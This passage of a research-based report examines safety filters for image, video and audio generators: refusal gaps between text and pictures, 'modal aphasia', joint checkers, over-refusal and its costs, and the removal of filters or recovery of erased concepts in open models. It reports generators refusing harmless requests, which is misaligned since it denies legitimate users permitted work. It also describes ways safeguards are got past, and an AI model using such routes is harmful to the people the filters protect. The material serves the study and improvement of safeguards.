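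Words, pictures and sound can also be harmless separately but hateful together. For example, a video could show rats in a cellar while a narrator says "Our new neighbours have arrived" over folk music from a particular country. The combination compares immigrants to vermin, but a system that checks each part separately might find nothing wrong.

Finally, a model may be unable to describe what it can draw. It might draw a football club's badge accurately but write that the eagle on it is a lion. That mistake is harmless, but such mistakes become a safety problem if a safeguard relies on what the model can state in text to control what it draws.

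### Refusing to write but not to draw

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested unified models, which can both interpret and produce images. The table shows how often two commercial products produced harmful content in five of the seven tasks, according to a panel of three AI judges.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Write text from a text request | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Make a picture from a text request | 26.4% | 44.0% |
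| Edit a picture | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combine two pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Edit a picture over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |

GPT-5 produced harmful pictures about four times as often as harmful text. But the picture requests came from 781 harmful scenarios and the text requests from a different set of 1,226, so the picture scenarios may have been harder to refuse. The Gemini comparison also used one model for pictures and another for text. The four picture tasks are easier to compare because they share the same scenarios. In those tasks, GPT-5 did worse when the harmful result came from combining two pictures than when a single text request described it.

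When GPT-5 refused a text task, the model itself usually declined in writing. In the picture tasks, every refusal by either product came from the surrounding system, which blocked the request. If that system missed a harmful request, the model didn't refuse it either.

Open-weight models often have no such system around them. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, found that the open model Show-o2 explicitly refused 51.9% of harmful text requests but none of the harmful picture requests. Every other open unified model they tested on picture generation also refused none. They attribute this to the models' design, in which a separate process makes the pictures and has no easy way to refuse.

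A model that never refuses may still produce few harmful pictures. When the judge was given the aim of each request, it rated 80.8% of the written answers from Emu3, another open model, as unsafe, but only 15.4% of its pictures. Like the weaker video generators, Emu3 may have been unable to draw what the user wanted.

Turning a language model into a unified model can also weaken its written refusals. Peng and colleagues gave 630 harmful text requests to the language model Qwen2.5-7B and to two unified models built on it, and measured the probability that each model would start its answer with a refusal. It was 94% for the original model, 17% for Tar-7B and about 0.002% for Bagel. The developers also changed the training data and other parts of the models, so the comparison doesn't prove that learning to generate images caused the drop.

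### One harmful request in 24 forms

A system can also apply its rules differently depending on the format of a request. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) converts each of 972 harmful requests (139 of them for hate speech) into 24 forms using text, images, video and speech, for a total of 23,328 test cases. Because the benchmark varies only the format of the input, it doesn't show whether a model would refuse to write something that it would draw.

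A model that can't understand a spoken request may give a harmless answer by accident. The researchers therefore asked each model to describe what it had received, and scored only the requests that it understood. If *h* is the share of those requests that produced harmful answers and *r* is the share that the model refused, then:

safety = (1 − *h*) × (1 + 0.5*r*) / 1.5

A model that refuses everything scores 1, while one that always gives a harmful answer scores 0. The consistency score depends on σ, the standard deviation of the model's safety scores across the 24 forms:

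consistency = e^(−5σ)

Identical safety scores in every form would give a consistency of 1. The table shows five of the 11 models.

| Model | Average safety | Safety in worst form | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

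Unified-IO 2 was the most consistent model but also the least safe, because it did badly in every form. Its consistency score corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04. VITA-1.5 was less consistent. Its safety averaged 0.90 when a request used only one modality, but was 0.35 in its worst form, which combined an image with text. A text-only test would have made it look much safer than it was.

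All 11 models were safest with a single modality, and most were least safe when a request combined pictures, sound and text. This fits the results of *VoxSafeBench*, in which switching plainly harmful requests from text to speech made little difference.

Some of the published scores don't match the rates behind them. Gemini 3 Pro's published average safety score is 0.78, but its rates of harmful answers and refusals imply about 0.69. The general pattern doesn't depend on that model.

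Safety training in one modality helped only partly in others. Before extra training, MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave harmful answers to 62.3% of the requests that combined text with a picture of written words. Training on a text-only safety dataset reduced this to 40.5%, and training on a dataset of images and text reduced it to 13.6%. The datasets and training methods differed in other ways, but two other datasets showed the same pattern.

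### Film posters that ChatGPT could draw but not describe

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, coined the term "modal aphasia" for models that can draw something accurately but can't describe it. In people, aphasia is a loss of the ability to produce or understand language.

In August 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to draw nine famous film posters from memory. In separate conversations, they asked it to describe the same posters without searching the web. It drew a nearly perfect copy of the *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* poster, but its written description gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added four characters who aren't on the poster, including Dumbledore and Draco Malfoy.

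An AI grader compared the drawings with the descriptions by listing requirements for each poster, such as "Harry Potter should be holding the Sword of Gryffindor", and marking both versions against the same list. The researchers repeated the process three times and checked the results by hand. On average, the descriptions failed about 45% of the requirements and the drawings about 6%.

The scoring made the descriptions look somewhat worse than they were. Whenever a drawing or description included an invented character or object, the researchers added a requirement that it should not be there. All of these inventions came from the descriptions, which were then almost bound to fail the new requirements. The researchers published the full counts for one grading run, which make it possible to leave those requirements out:

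descriptions: 43 failures out of 122 = 35%

drawings: 6 failures out of 122 = 5%

The descriptions still failed seven times as often as the drawings. The drawings had another small advantage because the researchers kept the most accurate one when ChatGPT offered several, though they report that the versions differed little.

This is strong evidence about ChatGPT in 2025 but weaker evidence about commercial models in general, because the study excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok, which couldn't draw the posters accurately. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's design, so outsiders can't be sure how closely its writing and drawing are connected.

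### The same gap in open models

To study the gap under controlled conditions, Aerni and colleagues trained two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, on pictures the models could not have seen. They changed only the language model in each, not the image components, so anything new the models learned had to be in the part that also writes text.

In one experiment, the models learned to draw 600 invented people from their names. Each portrait had a particular eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessory. The models then drew most of these features correctly, but when asked multiple-choice questions about the same people, they did little better than the roughly 20% expected from guessing.

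To test whether the models had just memorised whole pictures, another experiment used made-up words for colours, patterns, positions and shapes. The researchers trained the models on 672 of the 840 possible combinations. The models could also draw the other 168, so they had learned how to draw what each word stood for. But they couldn't explain the words. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but when asked what a position word meant, it did worse than the 25% expected from guessing.

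The models were probably trained to go from a name to a picture, but not from a name to a description. Film posters are a similar case, since web pages often show a title next to the poster but seldom describe the poster in detail. The open models' failure is less surprising than ChatGPT's because their new training included no descriptions. But it shows that learning to draw something doesn't automatically teach a model to describe it, even when the same network does both.

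ChatGPT's descriptions of the posters contained far more errors than its drawings, even when it was told to visualise each poster before describing it. The researchers suggest that models may need to produce actual pictures as part of their reasoning.

### When a text-only safeguard misses a picture

Aerni and colleagues then tested whether this gap could defeat a safeguard. They used feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content and trained Janus-Pro to draw them in response to both the common word and a rare expression. They then trained the model on text to refuse requests for pictures of feet. The refusal training covered the common word, similar terms and deliberate misspellings, but not the rare expression.

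The model refused 89% of requests that used the common word but only 24% of those that used the rare expression. It accepted all the requests for other subjects, so it hadn't become more likely to refuse everything. Refusal rates varied widely across the three training runs, but in each one the model refused the rare expression less often than the common word. It could still draw feet, because the training had taught it to refuse certain requests without removing its ability to fulfil them.

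The researchers deliberately created the link between the rare expression and the pictures, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Modal aphasia may not be the whole explanation, because refusal training often works less well on wording it didn't cover, even in models that only write text.

A production system with output blocking has another chance to catch the picture, whatever the user called it. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the image check missed 12.7% of rule-breaking pictures in the standard mode. Suppose a product had that check and a model that accepted 76% of the rare requests. If every accepted request produced a forbidden picture, the share that reached users would be:

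0.76 × 0.127 ≈ 10%

That is much better than 76%, but the estimate holds only if the image check detects these pictures as easily as those in OpenAI's test. It probably does for nudity, but perhaps not for an obscure hate symbol.

Modal aphasia can also mislead developers before release. If a model can't describe an extremist emblem, a developer who tests it only in writing might wrongly conclude that it can't draw the emblem. Filtering training data by caption has a similar weakness, because it misses forbidden pictures whose captions don't mention the forbidden content.

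### Why a caption and a picture need to be read together

A hateful meme often combines a picture and a short caption that would each be acceptable alone. Swapping the captions in an invented pair of memes shows why separate checks can't work:

| Caption | Picture of rats | Picture of a refugee family |
|---|---|---|
| "They multiply so fast" | Harmless | Hateful |
| "Our refugee neighbours have arrived" | Hateful | Harmless |

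Both captions and both pictures appear in a harmless meme, so banning any of them would block something innocent. Adding up separate risk scores doesn't help either. Let the captions score *c*₁ and *c*₂, let the pictures score *p*₁ and *p*₂, and suppose that the system blocks any meme whose total is above *t*. To block both hateful memes, it needs:

(*c*₁ + *p*₂) + (*c*₂ + *p*₁) > 2*t*

To allow both harmless ones, it needs:

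(*c*₁ + *p*₁) + (*c*₂ + *p*₂) ≤ 2*t*

The left-hand sides contain the same four numbers, so no set of scores can satisfy both conditions. The system has to account for how the caption changes the meaning of the picture.

A vision-language model (VLM) receives a meme's image and text together, which *Beyond Hate* (2026) gives as a reason for using VLMs to detect hateful memes. But the model may not connect the two. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that VLMs tend to ignore context and irony, and sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

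In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) built a test that makes such shortcuts easier to detect. They made ten versions of each of 500 memes, changing only the group the meme was about. The memes covered 25 techniques, such as sarcasm and visual metaphor, and included harmless uses such as counterspeech. Models that did well on older collections of memes performed almost at random on this one, which suggests that they had learned patterns specific to the older collections.

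On their own, the open VLMs had a macro-F1 of about 46% or 47%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes. Since two-thirds of the test memes were hateful, a model that called every meme hateful would have scored 40%. The researchers then used 500 memes to learn small adjustments to the models' internal calculations, which raised the score to between 72% and 75% without retraining the models. The models may therefore have already had more of the necessary knowledge than their first answers suggested, although the adjustments could also have taught them features specific to this set of memes.

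Video adds speech, music and on-screen text, and its meaning can change from one moment to the next. According to *CLARA* (2026), early detectors of hateful video mostly relied on transcripts or on titles, descriptions and comments, so they had much the same weakness as transcript-only audio filters. *Towards Training-free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that writes separate descriptions of the scene, on-screen text, speech and music, then analyses them together. For the invented rat video, the description of the music might show which immigrants the video was about.

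### One joint checker instead of several

A joint checker assesses all the parts of a request or file together and makes one decision. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the words "I want to fly" with a picture of someone standing on a rooftop. Each is harmless alone, but together they suggest a risk of suicide. AudioGuard, described earlier, uses written rules to combine separate scores, but someone has to think of each dangerous combination in advance.

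OmniGuard comes in two sizes, both built on open models that can process text, images, video and audio. It was trained on more than 210,000 examples labelled as safe or unsafe, with an explanation for each label written by larger AI models. It produces a label, the type of violation and an explanation. The table compares the larger version's F1 score with the best competing score in each test.

| Test | OmniGuard-7B | Best competitor |
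|---|---|---|
| Text, average of five tests | 77.2% | Qwen3-235B, 77.1% |
| Images, average of three tests | 74.9% | Qwen3-VL-235B, 75.2% |
| Video, SafeWatch-Bench | 90.9% | GPT-4o, 84.2% |
| Video, SafeSora | 71.8% | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 68.0% |
| Speech, MuTox | 43.7% | GPT-4o, 38.7% |
| Speech, WildGuard-TTS | 87.8% | GPT-4o, 81.6% |

OmniGuard-7B roughly matched models more than 30 times its size on text and images, and did better than its competitors on video and speech, but it still scored low on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech. Specialised models can do badly outside their intended use. For example, Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed to check conversations that include images, labelled every image in the image-only tests as safe.

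These results are better evidence that one model can check several types of content than that it understands them in combination, because 12 of the 15 tests used only one modality at a time. OmniGuard-7B also improved on its base model in all three tests that mixed modalities, but the paper reports only accuracy for those. It uses accuracy alone for test sets that contain only unsafe examples, so these three probably don't show how often OmniGuard would block harmless combinations.

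The explanations seem to have helped with mixed content. A version trained only on safe and unsafe labels did worse than the base model on two of the three mixed tests, while the version trained on explanations did better on all three. However, explanations take time to write, and the researchers had few public examples of mixed content to train on.

Jiang and colleagues tested joint checkers more directly with their 11,024 harmful requests for video with sound. In 1,450 of the requests, every input was harmless by itself, and in 2,350, every input was harmful. The other 7,224 mixed harmful and harmless inputs.

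The best existing checker in that test, from *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), can process text, images, video and audio together, but harmless inputs made it miss more harmful requests. It caught 88% of openly harmful requests when all four inputs were harmful, but 56% when only one was. To confirm the effect, Jiang and colleagues kept the same harmful input and gradually added harmless ones, and the checker's recall fell from 73% to 56%.

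Jiang and colleagues built their own checker, PerceptGuard, to deal with this. It gives each input a risk between 0 and 1 during training, and also gives one to the whole request. The training penalises the model when it breaks one of these rules:

- If harmless inputs combine into something harmful, the risk of the whole should be at least 0.2 above the highest separate risk.
- If one input is harmful, the risk of the whole should be no more than 0.05 below the risk of that input.
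- If the inputs and their combination are all harmless, the risk of the whole should be no more than 0.05 above the highest separate risk.

In the rat video, the picture, narration and music might each have a risk of 0.02, so the whole video should score at least 0.22. A score of 0.22 would still be too low to block the video if the threshold were 0.5. The model therefore also trains on whole requests labelled as safe or harmful, to learn which side of the threshold each belongs on.

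PerceptGuard caught 86.1% of the harmful requests, compared with 71.5% for GuardReasoner-Omni. A basic version caught 71.4%, and adding the three rules raised this to 76.2%. The rest of the improvement came from training on explanations and on labels for how a request's aim is hidden. PerceptGuard also wrongly flagged fewer harmless requests, 8.6% of 550 compared with 24.0% for GuardReasoner-Omni. It can decide without first writing an explanation, which avoids OmniGuard's delay.

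The comparison probably favours PerceptGuard somewhat, because its developers also designed the benchmark and trained PerceptGuard on the same broad types of disguise, though not on the test requests themselves. The figures also cover only the requests sent to the generators. PerceptGuard can judge a model's responses too, but its recall on requests doesn't show whether it would catch a hateful combination that first appears in the finished video, such as the spoken praise for an extremist network that Sora 2 added without being asked.

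## What do stricter filters block by mistake?

Some commercial filters raise far fewer false alarms than PerceptGuard. But because most users want nothing forbidden, even an accurate filter can block more legitimate requests than forbidden ones.

A classifier blocks a request or file when its score reaches a threshold chosen by the company. A lower threshold catches more forbidden material but also blocks more harmless material that resembles it, such as a history teacher's copy of a Nazi poster. Over-refusal therefore depends on both the threshold and the quality of the classifier.

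### One correct block in ten

In OpenAI's test, Sora 2's filters stopped 96.82% of unsafe extremist and hateful videos and allowed 99.11% of harmless ones. Suppose that people send a million requests, and that 1 in 1,000 would produce a video that breaks these rules:

forbidden videos stopped: 1,000 × 0.9682 ≈ 968

legitimate videos blocked: 999,000 × 0.0089 ≈ 8,900

share of blocks that are correct: 968 / (968 + 8,900) ≈ 10%

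About nine in ten blocks would be mistakes, even though the filter judges about 99% of all the videos correctly.

The figure of 1 rule-breaking request in 1,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If 1 request in 100 broke the rules, about half of the blocks would be correct, but if only 1 in 10,000 did, about 1% of them would be.

The error rates come from adversarial test prompts, so the harmless videos in the test probably looked more suspicious than ordinary users' videos. If the real false alarm rate were a tenth of the published one, about half of the blocks would be correct under the original assumption that 1 in 1,000 videos is harmful. But the calculation covers only extremism and hate, and filters for sex, violence and other subjects would add more mistakes.

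The table estimates the effect of different thresholds by assuming that the scores of forbidden and harmless videos form two bell curves of equal width. Under this assumption, OpenAI's published rates put the averages about 4.2 standard deviations apart. Only the 96.82% row uses those rates directly, and the other rows are estimates based on the assumption.

| Forbidden videos stopped | Missed, out of 1,000 | Legitimate videos blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
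|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 1,600 | 36% |
| 96.82% | 32 | 8,900 | 10% |
| 99% | 10 | 28,800 | 3% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 128,000 | 0.8% |

Blocking 99% of forbidden videos instead of 96.82% would catch 22 more of them, but it would also block about 20,000 more legitimate videos, or roughly 900 for each extra forbidden video caught. The stricter setting therefore makes sense only if missing one forbidden video does more harm than wrongly blocking about 900 legitimate ones.

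A company may reasonably accept more mistaken blocks for some kinds of material. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator, it didn't allow edits to realistic photographs of children, and it tuned an age classifier to treat borderline cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier correctly classified 97% of the children but only 77.6% of the adults. Some young-looking adults would therefore have been unable to edit photographs of themselves.

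### Stricter without being better

A system can become stricter without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one model, Gemma-3-12B, refused more requests of both kinds when researchers attached a blank image, which added no information, to written requests. Its refusal rate rose from 76.9% to 92.5% for harmful requests and from 4.5% to 15.6% for harmless ones.

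The bell-curve assumption gives a way to check whether the model's judgement improved. Let *z* convert each refusal rate into a position on the curve, measured in standard deviations:

separation = *z*(harmful requests refused) − *z*(harmless requests refused)

The separation between harmful and harmless requests was 2.43 without the blank image and 2.45 with it, so almost the whole effect was a change in the threshold for refusing. Adding filler text reduced the separation to 1.86, with the model refusing 90.7% of harmful requests and 29.6% of harmless ones. These models answer in text, so the figures don't apply directly to image generators, but a company that measured only refusals of harmful requests would have mistaken both changes for improvements.

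OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o's image generator show a similar trade-off. The company measured its prompt and image filters alone, then with the chat model's refusals added. The table shows how often each setup produced an unsafe image and how often it refused a permitted request.

| Test prompts | Unsafe, filters only | Unsafe, with chat refusals | Wrongly refused, filters only | Wrongly refused, with chat refusals |
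|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, abusive or hateful (red teamers) | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| Erotic (red teamers) | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Realistic scenarios, all subjects | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

For violent, abusive or hateful pictures, the extra layer nearly halved unsafe results but more than doubled wrongful refusals. Both effects were small on realistic prompts. OpenAI doesn't explain why realistic prompts produced unsafe images more often than most of the adversarial ones.

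OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't report a rate of wrongful refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether the models' lower rates of unsafe images come from more accurate filtering, stricter thresholds or both.

### How often do generators refuse harmless requests?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *OVERT*, the first large test of whether image generators refuse harmless prompts, a problem called over-refusal. They used a language model to write 4,600 prompts that look dangerous but aren't, in nine categories including discrimination, sexual content and violence. One asked for a tutorial on destroying structures with fireworks in the game Minecraft. They also wrote 1,785 harmful prompts for comparison.

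The researchers tested 1,800 of the harmless prompts on most of the generators and 900 on the web version of DALL·E 3. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the generator refused or made a harmless picture.

| Generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe response |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, web version | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
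| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

Safer generators generally refused more harmless requests. Across models and subjects, the rank correlation between safety and refusal of harmless requests was 0.898, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But DALL·E 3, used through the developer interface, was both safer than Imagen 3 and less likely to refuse a harmless prompt. Cheng and colleagues attribute this balance to a text filter that uses a language model.

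They suspect that the web version used the same filters with stricter settings. If so, the stricter settings raised safety by 15 percentage points but also raised refusals of harmless prompts by 33 points.

Some filters apparently reacted more to alarming words than to what the picture would show. In the illegal-activities category, FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts but only 58.4% of the harmful ones. The web version of DALL·E 3 had the same problem.

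The refusal rates in *OVERT* are much higher than an ordinary user would see. The researchers kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused, and they set FLUX1.1-Pro's safety filter to its strictest level. The "harmless" labels were also imperfect, since AI judges rated 5% to 11% of the results from those prompts as harmful. All five generators are now old.

Refusals can be very rare on everyday creative prompts. *AtelierEval* (2026), a test of how well people and language models write image prompts, recorded five refusals in 7,200 attempts. All five came from a version of FLUX, and human experts found the prompts safe. Over-refusal may therefore go almost unnoticed by most users while regularly obstructing people whose work involves sensitive subjects.

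### Who gets refused?

The best evidence about particular users comes from *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 13 queer artists used DALL·E 3 during a five-week series of workshops in early 2024. The system rejected 401 of their 2,092 prompts, or 19%. One artist asked for a picture of "intimacy" 24 times. The system refused five times, and none of the pictures it made showed a same-sex couple. Another artist struggled to make pictures critical of the police.

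The 19% isn't a rate of mistakes, because some participants were deliberately testing the limits and many repeated the same prompt. Some also wanted erotic images, which OpenAI's rules restrict. In those cases the filter may have worked as intended, and the artists were objecting to the rule itself.

Taylor and colleagues also found that "female" was among the words most strongly associated with rejection and "male" among those associated with acceptance. Words for the police and for sex also predicted rejection. The analysis can't show that any single word caused a refusal, but it fits what participants reported about trying to include women in their pictures.

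Users of OpenAI's developer forum report that filters still block ordinary pictures of women. In a thread called *API Issue*, one user described a blocked request for an aerobics programme with two women in leotards. The error message labelled the finished images sexual, although ChatGPT made the picture from the same prompt. These few complaints don't show how common the problem is.

Game designers run into similar problems. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

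The policy itself may be the problem for satirists. In its test of Images 2.5, OpenAI listed religious satire among the subjects that "should be protected against", so blocking a cartoon that mocks a television preacher could count as a correct decision.

People who describe hatred against themselves often need the same words and images as people who spread it. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which language models suppressed comedians' jokes about their own experiences as members of marginalised groups. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a later study of queer artists, quotes the same research as finding that moderation made the models "less useful" to these comedians. The comedians were writing text, but an image filter that can't identify who is speaking would have the same weakness.

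There seems to be no published measurement of mistaken refusals for teachers, for museums, or for Hindus, Buddhists and Jains who want a religious swastika. The nearest evidence on religion comes from *IMPLICIT-Bench*, in which the neutral prompts that Nano Banana 2 refused included one about how society sees Brahmins, a Hindu priestly caste. That prompt mentioned no symbol. If naming a religious group is enough to trigger a refusal, a request for a festival decoration with a swastika could easily be refused too, but this would need to be tested.

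### Asking users about their purpose

Before refusing to make a picture, a system could ask why the person wants it. This would help a history teacher, because the filter has no information about the purpose of the request.

Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless prompts that looked sexual or illegal, either by adding a safe context, such as an educational purpose, or by replacing sensitive words. Refusals by the web version of DALL·E 3 fell from 36.5% to 7.0% for the sexual category and from 74.0% to 3.0% for the illegal one. But only 66.2% of the rewritten prompts in the sexual category and 44.0% in the illegal one kept their original meaning, so many users would have received a different picture from the one they requested. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the added context from that of the changed words.

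FLUX1.1-Pro still refused more than 40% of the rewritten prompts in both categories. It relied on a filter that checked the finished image and did not receive the purpose stated in the prompt.

If a filter asks users why they want an image, dishonest users can easily lie to get it. Asking about purpose is therefore safest for images that would do limited harm if misused. It makes no sense for sexual images of real people, because the user's purpose doesn't show whether the person depicted consented.

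### Offering a safe picture instead

OpenAI already trains some models to make a harmless substitute. In the GPT-5 system card, it argued that choosing between full compliance and refusal works badly when the user's intent is unclear, and that a model can often answer safely at a general level.

Substituting safer content for what the user requested works better for text than for pictures. A general explanation of Nazi propaganda may be all a student needs, but a recruiting poster without the swastika is of little use in a lesson about Nazi symbols. To measure how much legitimate users lose, testers would have to ask them whether the substitute was good enough.

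A propagandist gains less from a substitute image than from getting the forbidden one by lying about its purpose. The exception is when a small edit in another tool would turn the substitute into the forbidden image, as with the Brennan Center's mail ballots.

### Looser settings for verified users

Taylor and colleagues suggest letting users opt in to reduced moderation of sexual or violent content, much as search engines let people turn off safe search. A stricter version would offer this only to users whose identity or profession the company has checked.

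The earlier calculation supports the idea for groups that rarely break the rules. If only 1 in 100,000 requests from verified museums were forbidden, Sora 2's filters would block about 10 forbidden videos and 8,900 legitimate ones in a million requests, so nearly every block would be a mistake.

Companies already adjust some protections to the user. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter limits on extremist content to people it believes are under 18. Its developer interface also has a "low" moderation setting. The user with the aerobics programme had already chosen it, but loosening one check does little if another still blocks the picture.

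Of the four remedies, this one is the most useful to a user acting in bad faith. Someone who gets a verified account, or buys access to one, can make everything the looser setting allows until the company notices. Verification makes misuse easier to trace, which may discourage it. But it also favours institutions over individuals, and an artist whose work reveals a private sexual identity may not want to give a company proof of who they are. The company should keep its strictest checks, such as those for non-consensual sexual images, for all users, verified or not.

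### Letting users appeal

An appeal lets a human reviewer look at the context the filter missed. It also produces examples of the filter's mistakes, which the company can use to improve the classifier instead of just moving its threshold.

Users need to know what happened before they can appeal. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that some language models refused political requests without explanation, while others cited law, policy or safety. Researchers at the University of Chicago examined the policies of 14 generative AI tools and found that guidance was often scattered across terms, FAQs and support pages. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), workshop participants argued that queer creators can't learn what triggered a removal or contest it because social media moderation is opaque, even when their income depends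 on the content.

OpenAI tells Sora users about enforcement actions and lets them respond, but it doesn't say in its system card whether this applies to every blocked video. The error message for the aerobics programme included a reference number for contacting support, but the user didn't contact them, expecting a complaint to achieve nothing.

Human review would be expensive at this scale. Suppose users appealed one in ten of the 8,900 wrongful blocks, and each review took two minutes. Reviewers would need about 30 hours for every million requests. At OpenAI's 4 billion images a week, the same rates would require roughly 3,000 full-time reviewers. This is a reason to reserve human review for cases where the user explains why the decision was wrong, or where the same filter has blocked many similar requests.

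Dishonest users gain comparatively little from appeals, because forbidden content is released only if the reviewer makes a mistake. The main risk is that detailed explanations reveal where the limits are. A company can reduce that risk by naming the rule a picture broke without identifying the detail that triggered the filter.

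## What can be done when the generator's own filter is missing or has failed?

Better thresholds and appeals help only while a company controls the generator. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the developer's filter, and forbidden content from any generator can end up on social media. The remaining options are to change the model, screen the altered versions of it that people share, and remove or label the content it produces.

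### Why a downloaded filter is optional

ChatGPT's checks run on OpenAI's servers, so users can't reach the image model without going through them. Stable Diffusion's checker is a separate program, and the image model works just as well without it. A school may want to run the checker, but other users can leave it out. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes the easy removal of such filters as the main challenge in making open-weight models safe. The developer also never receives the prompts, so it can't notice repeated misuse or suspend an account. Nor can it withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

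*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, October 2026) compared five open models with all external filters switched off. Three were standard releases. The other two, AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL, were community variants (models that users have trained further), which their distributors advertise as able to make sexual images. Eight people rated 1,500 images, including 50 from each model for each kind of harmful prompt. The table shows the share they considered at least mildly harmful in the way the prompt intended.

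| Model | Hateful | Sexual | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 70% | 36% | 66% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62% | 66% | 36% |
| Juggernaut-XL (community) | 36% | 50% | 40% |
| AbsoluteReality (community) | 32% | 54% | 46% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 28% | 32% | 34% |

Two standard models produced hateful pictures most often, so nobody needs a special variant to make them. For sexual images, the fairest comparison is between Stable Diffusion XL and Juggernaut-XL, which its makers built by training Stable Diffusion XL further. The rate rose from 32% to 50% after the further training, but with 50 images from each model, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 15. The researchers also ran OpenAI's moderation tool on a larger set of images, and it flagged 32.6% of Juggernaut-XL's pictures from sexual prompts and 10.6% of Stable Diffusion XL's, which makes a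 real difference more likely.

The same tool flagged only 10.4% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures, although people had rated 66% of the smaller sample as sexual. FLUX.1-dev's pictures may have been less explicit and therefore harder to detect.

FLUX.1-dev's harmful images were also the most realistic. The raters considered 30.9% of them clearly realistic, compared with 1.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Realism makes a fake sexual picture of a real person or a fake picture of a political event more dangerous, but a hateful cartoon can do harm without it.

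### What automated moderation missed

A social network that receives such pictures can't rely on the generator's filter, so it has to check them itself. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested three moderation systems on the rated images. The table shows each system's recall.

| System | Sexual | Violent | Hateful | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 70.7% | 63.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
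| OpenAI's moderation tool | 30.4% | 68.6% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Google's ShieldGemma | 20.1% | 37.2% | 56.0% | 31.7% |

Lowering the threshold on OpenAI's tool would catch many more sexual images, but no threshold would help with hateful ones. Given one harmful and one harmless image picked at random, the tool scores the harmful image higher 92% of the time for sexual content, so it can tell the two apart. For hateful content, the figure is 49%, which is no better than guessing.

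Like OpenAI's tool, ShieldGemma has no separate category for hateful images, so the researchers counted a flag for any reason as a detection. ShieldGemma's 56% is less impressive than it looks, because the tool may have flagged some hateful pictures for violence they also contained, and it flagged many pictures that weren't hateful.

The human ratings are also less certain for hate, with a Fleiss' kappa for agreement between raters of 0.61, compared with 0.85 for sexual content. All eight raters had a Greek cultural background, and they disagreed about pictures such as a rally with British flags. If mildly hateful pictures counted as safe, the average hate rate across the five models would fall from 46.0% to 27.6%.

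### Removing a concept from the model

When users can discard an external filter, a developer can instead try to make the model itself unable to draw certain things. This method, called concept removal or concept erasure, alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without retraining it from scratch.

In one common method, the developer reverses the effect of a word. Let *n*₀ be the noise that the original model predicts at a given step without a prompt, and *n*₁ its prediction when the prompt names the unwanted concept. The difference, *n*₁ − *n*₀, is the direction in which the concept pulls the picture. The developer then trains the model to respond to the concept with:

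new prediction = *n*₀ − λ(*n*₁ − *n*₀)

The positive number λ sets the strength of the effect. Because of the minus sign, naming the concept now pushes the picture away from it.

Such methods can work very well on prompts that are not attacks. *TEA* (2026) reports that its method removed more than 99% of the nudity that a detector had found in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures, leaving eight detections across 4,703 such prompts. But a model that avoids a concept may still be able to draw it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between steering a model away from a concept and destroying the underlying knowledge, and warns that a method can look robust in one kind of test and fail in another.

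Ordinary customisation can also bring back an erased concept. In *Erased but Recoverable* (November 2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues used several methods to remove guns from Stable Diffusion, then trained each altered model on four pictures of a dog. The table shows how often guns reappeared in a basic test and in an adversarial test, which searches for prompts that recover the concept.

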